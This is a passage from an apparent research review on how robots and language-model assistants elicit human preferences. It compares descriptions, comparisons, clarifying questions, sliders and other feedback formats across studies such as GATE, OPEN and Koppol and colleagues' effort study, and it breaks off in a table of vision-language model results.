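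*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), which introduced the mushroom task, tested when it helps a listener to consider why a speaker chose a remark as well as what the remark literally means. It used 2,772 remarks from people to compare this pragmatic listener with one that takes remarks literally.

| Kind of remark | Number | Average change in reward from pragmatic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,203 | +0.42 |
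| Description | 1,569 | −0.07 |

An instruction covers only the choice at hand, so a listener who asks why the speaker gave it can learn something that applies to other choices. A description already states something general, and with descriptions this extra reasoning slightly reduced the reward on average. The pragmatic listener sometimes ended up with beliefs that didn't fit the description's literal meaning.

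This conflicts with the result of the 2020 game, where the pragmatic program learned far more from descriptions than the literal one did. The two programs reasoned differently, and the games differed too, so the results show that the value of ignoring unmentioned features depends on the task, not that it is a bad idea in general. A designer would have to check that people mention the features that matter before letting a robot ignore the ones they leave out.

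### Thirty-six mushroom foragers

Peng and colleagues also ran their mushroom task with 36 people recruited online and split into three groups of 12. The first group only compared mushrooms. The second also gave a preference on each feature, and the third added a description of what mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions.

As in simulation, the third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models for a given number of questions, especially when few features mattered. People can therefore give descriptions good enough to learn from.

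However, each person was given a written reward function, learned to calculate tastiness scores from it, and answered according to those scores rather than their own preferences. They could describe what mattered by reading it off the sheet, without having to work out why one option felt better.

Because everyone was given the same reward functions, the researchers could also train each model on answers sampled from the whole group. A household robot can learn only from its own users, who may disagree with each other.

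Accuracy per question also overstates the advantage of the richer questions. A person who compares two mushrooms and then judges six features has given seven answers, but this counts as one question. That person cares whether the extra answers take much extra effort. Peng and colleagues measured the total time and asked participants to rate statements about difficulty and frustration from 1 to 7. They tested both richer kinds of question against comparisons alone.

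| Measure | With feature preferences | With feature preferences and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Describing preferences was harder | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustration | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| More time | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Neither group differed significantly from the first in how accurately they felt they could communicate which mushroom was best.

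Peng and colleagues conclude that the full method doesn't significantly increase effort. Their tests found no significant increase, but they could easily have missed a real one. With 12 people in each group, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as one standard deviation, which is a big effect, so it would often miss a moderate increase in effort.

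The pattern is also strange because the third group should have needed more time than the second, not less. According to the paper, they did everything the second group did and also wrote a description. Perhaps they gave preferences only for the features they mentioned, which would fit Peng and colleagues' view that describing the important features is more natural than judging all of them. Each person tried only one kind of question, so the second group may also have just happened to include slower and more easily frustrated people. The kitchen study avoided that problem by having everyone use both methods.

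### Replacing comparisons or adding to them

Neither study tested the other's approach. Yang and colleagues did not test having users pick a clip and then explain their choice, and Peng and colleagues did not test having people give only a description. We can roughly estimate the trade-off using the assumed times and the 90% reliable comparison from the earlier example with six kitchen preferences. Here the sentence covers two preferences, neither of which the comparison tests.

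| Feedback | Bits per minute, 2-second clips | Bits per minute, 20-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Sentence only, understood | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Comparison and sentence, understood | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Sentence only, each preference misread 20% of the time | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Comparison and sentence, each preference misread 20% of the time | 3.3 | 1.2 |

When clips are short, adding a comparison to a sentence is worthwhile whether or not the robot understands the sentence, because the second clip takes almost no time to watch. When clips are long, the comparison is still worth keeping if the robot often misreads sentences. If the robot understands them, the second clip takes more time than it is worth, and a sentence alone is better. Peng and colleagues' approach therefore suits the mushroom task, where people can take in the two pictures quickly, and Yang and colleagues'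 approach suits the slow kitchen arm if its encoders are reliable.

Another reason to keep the comparison, which these figures don't measure, is that it can reveal when the robot has misunderstood the user. A choice between two real clips means the same thing however badly the robot interprets English. In Yang and colleagues' system, the user never sees the imagined clip that she supposedly prefers, so she can't tell at once if the encoder has misinterpreted her words. She might notice when she saw the robot's best clip, but the study used her ratings only to evaluate the method, not to correct the system.

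Replacing comparisons makes more sense when people can't manage many of them. Shankar and colleagues used only participants' remarks to set their assistive robot's behaviour. The remarks averaged 73 words and ranged from 4 to 226, so they were often much more detailed than "move faster". Participants generally found the resulting settings appropriate, and occupational therapists judged that the settings matched what participants had asked for. But the researchers couldn't evaluate these settings against ones learned from comparisons, because participants ran out of time before finishing the comparisons.

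A system can also use both kinds of feedback without asking for both every time. MAPLE, a system by Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), uses a language model to represent which preference functions are likely, given a person's remarks and her rankings of movements. It then chooses further questions to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Such a system could learn which features matter from a remark, and how much each one matters from the rankings.

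In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot supplies the explanation instead. Participants answer ten comparisons for each of two tasks. In some conditions, a sentence beforehand names the feature that the robot's reward function doesn't yet specify properly. This feature involves a laptop in one task and a person in the other. The researchers expected the explanation to make the questions easier to answer and the learned rewards more accurate. Participants still only have to click, but they know what to look for in two clips that may differ in several ways. However, naming a feature may make them give it more weight than they otherwise would.

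## Preferences elicited by a language model that asks questions

An owner can tell her robot that its sleeve might catch on the pan's handle only if she thinks of it. If the robot asks whether its sleeve should stay clear of the handle, she only has to say yes. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with a language model as the interviewer. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model writes its own questions one at a time, and each question can build on the previous answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) revised the paper under the same title, keeping the same participants but adding analyses and reporting a different main result.

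### Effort against errors

GATE aims to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, which is everything the person has told the system. C(s) is the effort the person spent providing it, measured for example in minutes or words typed. The function f gives the person's judgement of each case, f̂(s) gives the system's prediction from the specification, and A measures how much the two differ. The weights α and β set how much effort avoiding an error is worth.

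Whether answering a language model's questions is worth the user's time depends on how often they will use the result. If five minutes of questions reduce a news recommender's error rate from 30% to 20%, the user avoids two errors over 20 recommendations, which is 2.5 minutes of answering per error avoided. Over 1,000 recommendations, they avoid 100 errors, and the time per error falls to 3 seconds.

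Li and colleagues gave every method five minutes and compared how well the system then predicted people's judgements, rather than choosing values for α and β or optimising the sum directly. They also asked people how mentally demanding the five minutes had been.

### Six ways to spend five minutes

The experiment compared three ways of asking with three rivals.

| Method | What the person does | Tested on |
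|---|---|---|
| Invented examples | Judges cases that GPT-4 makes up, such as an article on fusion cuisine | All three domains |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answers questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health | All three domains |
| Open questions | Answers questions such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them | All three domains |
| Labelling examples | Judges random articles from a collection of 160,000 | Articles |
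| Active selection | Judges articles that a program takes in turn from 15 groups of similar ones | Articles |
| Self-written prompt | Writes a paragraph about their preferences | All three domains |

For the three ways of asking, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to produce the most informative question or example about something it hadn't covered yet, and to keep questions short and free of jargon. People could type as much as they liked in reply, even to a yes-or-no question, but they couldn't ask anything back. The researchers had tried free conversation in early experiments but dropped it because the model repeated itself, became incoherent or went off task in response to the person's latest remark.

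The study had 388 participants. Each used one method in one domain, with 19 to 31 people per combination. Afterwards they judged a set of test cases:

- whether they would like to read each of 16 articles
- whether it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations
- whether each of 54 strings of text looked like a well-formed email address.

GPT-4 then read what each person had said and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each case. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 80% for yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

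The main measure was how far this score rose above its starting level, added up over the five minutes, so methods that learn early score higher. For example, a method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stays level gets 0.45, while one that climbs steadily to the same 0.10 over the five minutes gets 0.25. Time spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond was not counted.

People's judgements varied enough to make the interviews worthwhile. The entropy of their answers, averaged over test cases, was 0.77 bits, about the same as for a 77% to 23% split between two answers.

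### Questions against self-written prompts

In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues report that their methods beat self-written prompts in 6 of 10 settings at the end of the five minutes and in 7 of 10 over time. They don't explain what the ten settings are, and testing three ways of asking in three domains would give only nine. Yes-or-no questions beat self-written prompts in every domain, although the advantage wasn't statistically significant for moral judgements.

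The 2025 version leaves out these counts and emphasises open questions instead. It also shows how much the result depends on the domain.

| Domain | Open questions compared with a self-written prompt | Ways of asking that significantly beat no elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Significantly better | All three |
| Stealing bread | About equal | All three |
| Email addresses | Significantly better | Invented examples only |

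The email result is weaker than it looks, because self-written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information about the person. Open questions could therefore beat the prompts without being significantly better than no elicitation.

For articles, open questions also significantly beat both labelling methods. This doesn't show that open questions would beat well-chosen examples, because the active selection only spread its examples across topics and ignored the person's previous answers. In simulation, Li and colleagues also tried selecting the examples whose answers the model was least sure of and found no significant difference, but uncertainty about an answer is only part of information gain.

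The interviews' advantage was also partly speed. They reached a good score sooner than the rival methods and then levelled off, so Li and colleagues suggest that continuing past that point may not be worthwhile. At the end of the five minutes, the interviews still generally did better than the rival methods, but not always by a statistically significant margin.

The results partly held up with other models. When GPT-4o made predictions from the same transcripts, open questions were still significantly better than every other method for articles but fell behind for email addresses. Mixtral, an open-weight model, did about as well as GPT-4 on articles, both at asking questions and at making predictions. However, it tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. It asked one participant who liked post-apocalyptic fiction more than ten further questions about it, and when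 the participant asked to talk about running instead, it asked about running in emergencies.

People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. They rated mental demand on a scale from 1 to 7, with wording from the NASA-TLX.

### The question does part of the work

GPT-4 learned at least as much from people who answered yes-or-no questions as from people who wrote a whole paragraph, even though a paragraph can carry more information.

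One explanation is that a question mentions a preference the person would otherwise have to think of herself. Take the owner with six independent yes-or-no preferences about her kitchen robot. If she writes a paragraph that covers two of them, the robot still has 4 bits of uncertainty. Four more answers of one bit each would remove it, provided the robot asks about the other four preferences. She doesn't have to remember that she cares where the robot puts things down, because the robot asks her about it.

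The participants' ratings suggest that people who wrote their own prompts left things out without noticing. They rated how comprehensively they had covered their preferences, then rated this again after seeing the test cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral judgements. The interviews raised issues that people hadn't considered, particularly about email addresses and stealing bread, where there are more unusual cases to overlook.

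The experiment doesn't show how much yes-or-no answers alone could achieve, because some people added details to theirs. One said that email addresses could have subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. Another asked for a limit of 128 characters. The researchers would have needed a version with only "yes" and "no" buttons to separate the value of the question from the value of these details.

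The explanation also assumes that the model's training covered what tends to matter. GPT-4's training data presumably included a lot about email formats and news topics. A robot that had never encountered a loose sleeve near a pan might use up its five minutes asking about speed and distance.

### When a stated rule is wrong

One participant in the email task wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". In earlier experiments, language mostly failed because a system misread a remark or a person left something out. Here the participant stated a clear rule that GPT-4 could interpret correctly, but the rule didn't match the participant's own judgement. A system that stored the rule as a constraint would have rejected every .edu address.

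The participant probably listed the endings that came to mind, without meaning to exclude the rest. An interviewer can catch this kind of mistake by asking about a specific case, such as whether "user@domain.edu" is acceptable. Questions about invented examples do this, which may be why they were the only type of question that significantly beat no elicitation for email addresses. The constraint-search system of Li, Jiang and Li similarly tested each requirement before adopting it.

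Questions can also create errors, because a one-word answer can be ambiguous even when the question seems simple. When the interviewer asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, another participant said no and later accepted "user@domain.edu". The two judgements are compatible, because an address can contain a period without needing one, though Li and colleagues call the answer noisy. GPT-4o took the "no" to mean that periods were unacceptable and predicted that the person would reject the address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it.

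The study also treats the later judgement as the true preference. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition about each test case, even if it conflicted with what they had said before. That makes sense for recommending articles, where the aim is to predict what someone will click on. For a safety rule, the owner might want her considered statement to override a careless click. If the two conflict, a system could point this out and ask her which to follow.

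### Calculating which question to ask

GATE tells a language model to ask an informative question but doesn't calculate how informative it is. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added that calculation. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
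2. A statistical model represents the person's preferences as a weight for each feature. It starts out most uncertain about the weights of the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The program finds the comparison with the greatest expected information gain. Each option has two of the ten features, which allows 990 different comparisons.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
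5. The person picks an option, and the program updates the weights with Bayes' rule.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs taken from the *New York Times*. Handa and colleagues varied which system chose the questions and which made the predictions, so the results show where the improvement came from.

The statistical model made better predictions from the calculated comparisons than from comparisons GPT-4 came up with. It also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did when both used the same kind of comparisons. So GPT-4 was worse both at choosing what to compare and at keeping track of what the answers implied.

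When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions far outperformed comparisons, whether GPT-4 or the calculation had chosen the comparisons. The full OPEN system, which uses comparisons, still did better overall, but only because its statistical model made better use of the answers. That model can't read free text, and the experiment didn't combine open questions with a learner that tracks how much each feature matters. The study therefore doesn't show that comparisons are better than open questions.

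The wording also mattered. In one version, people saw the calculated comparison as a list of features marked present or absent and had to interpret it themselves. The system then learned significantly less about their preferences, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". People rated all the versions as about equally mentally demanding.

Handa and colleagues also tested whether people could have stated their priorities directly. They asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, converted the ranks into weights using two formulas, and used each set of weights to predict the participants' choices. These predictions were poor compared with those from the weights OPEN had learned. This suggests that, beyond the single mistake about email endings, people are often wrong about how their priorities translate into choices. It further supports using language to find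 out which features matter and comparisons to find out how much.

OPEN can't discover a preference outside its ten features, and the experiment covered only news articles. *APRICOT* (2024) loosens the restriction on features for a robot that has already seen demonstrations. A language model writes yes-or-no questions about the differences between candidate preferences, and the robot asks the one with the highest expected information gain. To predict the answers, a language model simulates a user with each candidate preference.

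For example, suppose a robot considers four rules about pans equally likely, and its owner makes no mistakes.

| Rule the owner may have in mind | May the arm cross a cold pan? | May it cross a hot pan in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Never cross any pan | No | No |
| Cross only cold pans | Yes | No |
| Cross hot pans only in an emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Cross any pan at any time | Yes | Yes |

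The question about the cold pan is worth 0.81 bits, because three of the four rules lead to the same answer. The question about an emergency splits the rules evenly, so it is worth a full bit. These values depend on the accuracy of the role-play. If the language model wrongly assumes that cautious owners make no exceptions for emergencies, the robot will overrate the question and misinterpret the answer.

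*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) also chooses questions by simulating the possible answers. It trains the model to predict held-out answers so that the model's uncertainty estimates become more reliable. The paper applies the method to opinion polls and student assessments, where the interviewer wants to learn as much as possible from a few questions.

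### Training a model to ask

A designer could also train the language model itself to ask better questions. Ordinary preference training may have the opposite effect, because it rewards a good answer to a single message rather than a question that would lead to a better answer later. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research linking RLHF to fewer follow-up questions.

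Mistral-7B, a small language model, was trained to ask users questions about requests such as which wine goes with steak. A larger model played the user, following a written persona that Mistral-7B couldn't see. GPT-4 could see the persona and wrote an ideal answer for it. For each request and persona, the program simulated ten conversations of up to three questions, then trained Mistral-7B on the one that made the ideal answer most probable according to the original model. The procedure then repeated with the improved model.

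After two rounds, the trained model's answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's answers. The training also had to include the model's own final answers, because a model trained only on questions became worse at answering. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers instead of the model's own led it to make things up, probably because those answers included persona details that the conversation had never revealed.

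Part of the improvement wasn't specific to the user. In a control test, the ideal answer still became more probable over the rounds of training when the user's replies came from the wrong persona, though it remained much less probable than with the right one. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the personas overlap, so someone else's taste in music or food can still be a useful guide.

The training also ignored the specification cost in the GATE objective, apart from the limit of three questions, and reduced only disagreement. A simulated user never finds a question tedious or refuses to answer. Li and colleagues found that simulated users predicted fairly well which methods worked for people on articles and email addresses, but not on moral judgements.

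*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask a sequence of questions. The method starts with a complete user profile, generates questions that the profile answers, and removes those answers one step at a time. The model is then trained to ask questions that recover the missing information. The paper reports that this made the model significantly better at asking "funnel" questions, which usually start broad and become more specific.

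It is less clear how often current assistants ask clarifying questions in everyday use. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still scarce in practice, despite existing training methods and benchmarks. But in *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say that assistants increasingly ask such questions, citing product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both could be true if assistants ask more often than they used to but still rarely.

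### Whether people tolerate the questions

Participants in the older studies had mixed feelings about being interviewed. When GPT-4 asked open questions in the OPEN experiment, one person complained it kept repeating the same question. Another felt the chatbot had its own "agenda" and ignored much of what they wrote. These complaints are about poor questions, so they don't show that people object to questions in general.

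Zheng and colleagues tested how people react to good questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated constraint with a preference that the request left open. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about those preferences, each with two options. For the other half, it answered immediately and filled in the open preferences at random.

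People found the questions useful, rating them 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 on average, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. They also felt better understood and were more satisfied with the assistant than people who had received no questions.

GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each part of a decision, and the team used the one that two researchers rated best, so the result doesn't show that people would like the questions an assistant asks on its own. Participants also got exactly two questions per decision, with answers to choose from, which is much less work than five minutes of open questions about their hobbies.

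### Whether questions influence people

A question can also change what someone wants, or at least what they say they want. A robot that asks whether its sleeve should stay clear of the handle may make its owner worry about sleeves when she otherwise wouldn't have.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of interviewed people who said yes with the share among people who had written their own prompts. The shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had no visible effect on people's preferences.

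The check could have missed a fairly large effect on any one question. For articles, it compared 30 prompt writers with 92 people who had been through an interview. If half of all people would say yes, chance alone could produce a difference of 20 percentage points between groups of that size. The comparison would also miss changes that cancel out, for example if an interview made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. A study could detect such changes by asking the same people before and after the interview.

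It also gives little information about the answers people gave during the interview. The participant who liked post-apocalyptic fiction had never read about its lessons for emergency shelters but told Mixtral that the topic sounded interesting. A system could easily record this as an existing interest, even though Mixtral's question had introduced the idea.

Zheng and colleagues found that the assistant's questions also affected how carefully people checked its answer. Each participant received one answer that met all the constraints and two that each violated one. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. It would then recommend a lock that they could install but that took two weeks to arrive, although the request had set a one-week deadline.

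| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Requested a change because of a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Felt a need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers fitted people's preferences better after people had stated them. But acceptance rose almost as much for wrong answers as for correct ones. The reading times also leave out the time people spent answering the questions, so they don't show that the whole exchange was faster.

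The effect was strongest in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the part it hadn't asked about. They also pointed out the mistake less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or that people may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the paragraphs about those parts always followed the person's choice.

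This matters most for constraints. After the assistant asked about a preference, people were less likely to notice that it had broken a rule they had already been given. Likewise, a robot that asks its owner where to put the spoon could make her less likely to notice if its arm passes over the pan. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should recheck the constraints in the parts it asked about, since it can identify those parts. Nobody in the experiment had to live with the lock they accepted, so people might be more careful with their own money or a real stove.

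## How much effort each kind of feedback takes

The studies of the kitchen robot and the mushroom game mainly measured how much a system learned, with time and effort as secondary concerns. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) trained no system and measured only how people coped with four kinds of feedback.

### Four kinds of feedback in two tasks

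Half of the 144 participants worked with a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land upright between two flags. The other half worked with photographs and one-word captions. Each participant answered five questions for each of the four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Labelling | Give one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
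| Comparing | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a video | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify the caption |

Koppol and colleagues expected feedback to be harder to give when there are more possible answers. A label or a comparison has two, marking has many more, and a demonstration has the most. If they were right, the formats that can carry the most information would also be the most tiring.

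After giving each kind of feedback, participants used a nine-point scale to rate how much mental effort it took. While giving the feedback, they also pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and a slower reaction was meant to indicate a higher cognitive load. The table lists the statistically significant differences, and its last row gives the order in which participants preferred the four kinds of feedback.

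| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Marking highest; comparing higher than labelling | Marking highest |
| Time per answer | Marking longest; comparing longer than demonstrating and labelling | Marking longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating and labelling than for comparing and marking | Highest for demonstrating, then labelling |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than when labelling | Fastest when marking |
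| Preference | Demonstrating, comparing, labelling, marking | Labelling, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

Participants in both tasks also found marking the most frustrating kind of feedback and the hardest to use, as predicted. Contrary to the prediction, they found demonstrating among the easiest, even though a demonstration has a far larger capacity than a click because it offers four possible actions at every moment. An answer's capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much effort it takes to give. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts when demonstrating and don't consider every path the lander could fly.

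The lander results also contradict the common assumption that comparisons are quicker to give than demonstrations, probably because people had to watch two landings to compare them but fly only one to demonstrate. In the caption task, where people could read both options at a glance, comparing took no longer than demonstrating.

In the lander task, people preferred comparing over labelling, even though they rated comparing as harder and took longer to do it. The study doesn't explain why they preferred it.

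The tasks were simple, and the researchers deliberately picked the easiest version of each kind of feedback. Steering a lander with a few keys is much easier than steering a robot arm with many joints. The researchers used time and confidence as stand-ins for performance and didn't assess the quality of the demonstrations, so some of the quick, easy landings may have been poor examples to learn from. Nobody had a conversation or wrote a full sentence, so the results don't show how language compares with the other four kinds of feedback.

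### When two measures of effort disagree

In the caption task, people rated marking as the hardest of the four kinds of feedback. But they reacted to the circle fastest while marking, so by that measure it was the least demanding.

One possible explanation, according to Koppol and colleagues, is that people had more opportunities to respond to the circle when giving feedback they found harder, because they took longer over it. Someone selecting parts of a still photograph can also glance at the circle between clicks more easily than someone landing a spacecraft can look away. That would explain why people reacted more slowly during demonstrations than during labelling, even though they didn't rate demonstrating as significantly harder. If so, reaction time depends partly on how continuously a task occupies someone's eyes and hands, not just on its demands on their working memory.

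People may rate a format as effortful because they dislike it. Participants also found marking frustrating and needlessly complex, and a confusing slider could raise the effort rating without taking up much working memory.

This matters for the kitchen robot and mushroom game studies, which relied on ratings and the time people took. Ratings are good evidence of how a format feels to use, and so probably of whether people will keep using it. They are weaker evidence that it leaves people with more attention to spare, which is what the owner needs to know if she wants to correct her robot while stirring a sauce.

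### A slider instead of a choice

A small change to a comparison can also make it harder to answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people position a slider between two movements to show how much they preferred one to the other. The alternative was a choice of three answers: the first movement, the second, or "About Equal". The slider had 21 positions, so it could carry up to 4.4 bits, against 1.6 for the three-answer choice.

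People watched videos of a robot serving a drink and answered ten questions with each method. Their preferences could depend on which drink it brought, how fast it moved and whether it carried the drink over a pan, among other things. In one experiment with 18 people, the questions for this comparison were chosen at random. In another with 14, the robot chose them by information gain.

In both experiments, the reward functions learned from the slider were significantly better at predicting people's answers to ten further slider questions. But people rated the plain choice as slightly and consistently easier (p < 0.01). They didn't find the slider significantly more expressive or rate the robot's best movement significantly higher after using it.

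The benefit may have been hard to notice partly because people can't place a slider very precisely. After pilot trials, the researchers assumed that people's positions varied with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. If every intended position is equally likely, the slider then conveys only about 0.9 bits about what the person meant, compared with about 0.7 for the plain choice. There was also little room for improvement, because in a driving simulation 20 well-chosen plain choices already led to behaviour that earned 97% of the best possible reward. The slider raised this to 100%.

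Wilde and colleagues conclude that the slider's better learning outweighs its small loss of ease. That is reasonable if a designer wants to predict a person's judgements in detail. If the robot only has to pick one good movement, the experiments give little reason to prefer the slider. For recommender systems, *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) cites a similar argument by Graus and Willemsen that choosing between items takes less effort than rating them.

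### Explaining tastes to a recommender

Researchers who build recommender systems have long had to decide how much to ask of a new user. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) first studied how people explain their tastes when they can say anything. They asked 23 employees of a software company to pick their favourites from 12 articles and 12 pictures and explain their choices.

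Many reasons were concrete, such as a hobby or a plan. Others were emotional reactions or associations, which the researchers describe as typically hard to articulate. These came up 77% of the time for pictures and 32% of the time for articles. How hard it is to put a preference into words therefore probably depends on the subject. An owner can easily say she wants the arm to avoid the pan, but she may struggle to say why a movement looks clumsy.

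The team then turned the most general reasons into a questionnaire with four questions, such as which activities people enjoy and what goals they have. People answered by ticking boxes, so the study tests better-chosen options, not free language. The team compared the questionnaire with three existing methods among 518 people recruited online. Each person used one method and then bookmarked articles and pictures, and a program tried to predict the bookmarks from the person's answers. The last column gives the F1 score of those predictions (higher is better).

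| Method | Rated effort, from 1 to 7 | Median time | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick categories of interest | 2.27 | 16 seconds | 0.30 |
| Answer a personality quiz | 2.30 | 29 seconds | 0.26 |
| Tick reasons | 2.26 | 38 seconds | 0.34 |
| Rate 12 items | 2.53 | 55 seconds | 0.30 |

Ticking reasons gave the best predictions and felt no harder than ticking categories, although it took more than twice as long. The only significant difference in effort was between categories and rated items. All the methods were so short that, on average, people didn't find any of them taxing, so the ratings don't show how much longer a questionnaire could get before people minded.

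People also misjudged what a system could learn from their answers. They rated the categories as more informative than the reasons (4.64 against 3.92 out of 7), but the reasons led to better predictions. Schnabel and colleagues therefore had to measure accuracy separately. Similarly, when users of a robot say that one method let them express themselves better, that may not mean the robot learned more from it.

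Amounts of feedback are harder to compare when some of it is free text. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) raises the question of how many ratings a written summary of a user's tastes is worth, and calls for evaluations that count cognitive effort as well as time. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) provides a partial answer for films. Its 153 participants first described what they liked and disliked, then gave five examples of each.

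| Task | Median time |
|---|---|
| Describe likes | 67 seconds |
| Describe dislikes | 38 seconds |
| Give five liked items | 174 seconds |
| Give five disliked items | 175 seconds |

For new users, recommendations based on a short paragraph were about as good as those based on roughly ten named films, and the paragraph took less than a third of the time to write. But naming a film is slower than rating one already on the screen. In the study by Schnabel and colleagues, people rated 12 given items in 55 seconds. The two studies used different items and tests, so they don't show whether writing a description or rating given items is a better use of a minute.

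### Chat against buttons

A conversational recommender can let people answer by typing or clicking. Ma, Kleemann and Ziegler (2021), in *Mixed-Modality Interaction in Conversational Recommender Systems*, showed 54 people two videos of a customer talking to a bicycle shop's chatbot. In one, the customer typed everything. In the other, the chatbot also offered buttons, checkboxes, sliders and drop-down lists.

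The two versions differed significantly on only one of 15 questions. People expected the version with buttons to be less frustrating, rating it 3.89 on a scale where 5 meant satisfying, against 3.50 for typing alone. With 15 questions, one such result could easily occur by chance. When people rated the individual ways of answering, they liked the buttons, checkboxes and sliders significantly more than free text, but didn't find them significantly more efficient or precise.

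The comments show more clearly why free text takes effort. Some people worried that they wouldn't know exactly what they wanted or how to put it. Others doubted that the chatbot would interpret their answer correctly, and one said an open question has "so many ways to respond". Buttons also gave people ideas they might not have had. But some felt that typing was more like talking to a real person and that the buttons were too limiting.

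Nobody in this study used the chatbot, so the comments show what people expected to find difficult. In *An investigation on the user interaction modes of conversational recommender systems*, Narducci, Basile and colleagues had people use a working music recommender with buttons, natural language or both, and the combination worked best. Only 54 of the 110 participants finished. If the others gave up because it was tedious, the results understate how much effort the interaction takes.

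In *An investigation on the impact of natural language on conversational recommendations*, Iovine, Narducci and colleagues (2021) likewise report that natural language can improve the experience but that designers need to fix some critical problems with it. These chatbots predate current language models, which understand far more of what people type. Better understanding should reduce the need to rephrase, but it doesn't help someone who can't think of what to say.

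### Half an hour of corrections

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, and a task that people don't mind doing five times may become tiresome by the fiftieth. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined how feedback changes over a longer session. In the study, 136 people had 30 minutes to check AI-written descriptions of up to 100 short video clips. Half of the descriptions contained at least one mistake.

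Each person used one of four methods throughout: judging the description right or wrong, selecting the words that were wrong, replacing those words, or writing free text. The researchers split the trials into four quarters and analysed the descriptions that contained mistakes. They adjusted response times for the length of the clip and the number of parts in the description, such as the person, the action and the object.

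Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by selecting words. Correcting words and writing free text both took significantly longer than selecting, but did not differ significantly from each other overall. All four methods became faster with practice, mostly between the first and second quarters.

Quality was the share of parts that a person handled correctly, by keeping the right ones and fixing the wrong ones. Free text scored highest over the whole session, partly because people could earn extra points by adding accurate details, whereas a yes-or-no answer could only score 0 or 1.

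The advantage didn't last. In the final quarter, free text became faster than correcting words, but its quality fell below that of both correcting and selecting. Those two stayed more consistent, perhaps because both made people look at each word. Anyone who measured only response time would have missed the drop in quality and concluded that people had become more efficient at writing free text.

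Shahriari and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue and loss of interest, but they measured effort by response time and didn't ask people how demanding the work was. The participants were there for extra credit and had no stake in the result. An owner who has to live with her robot might stay careful for longer, but she is also less likely to correct it a hundred times in a row.

The researchers also trained two vision-language models on the feedback and tested whether they could tell if a description was accurate.

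| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
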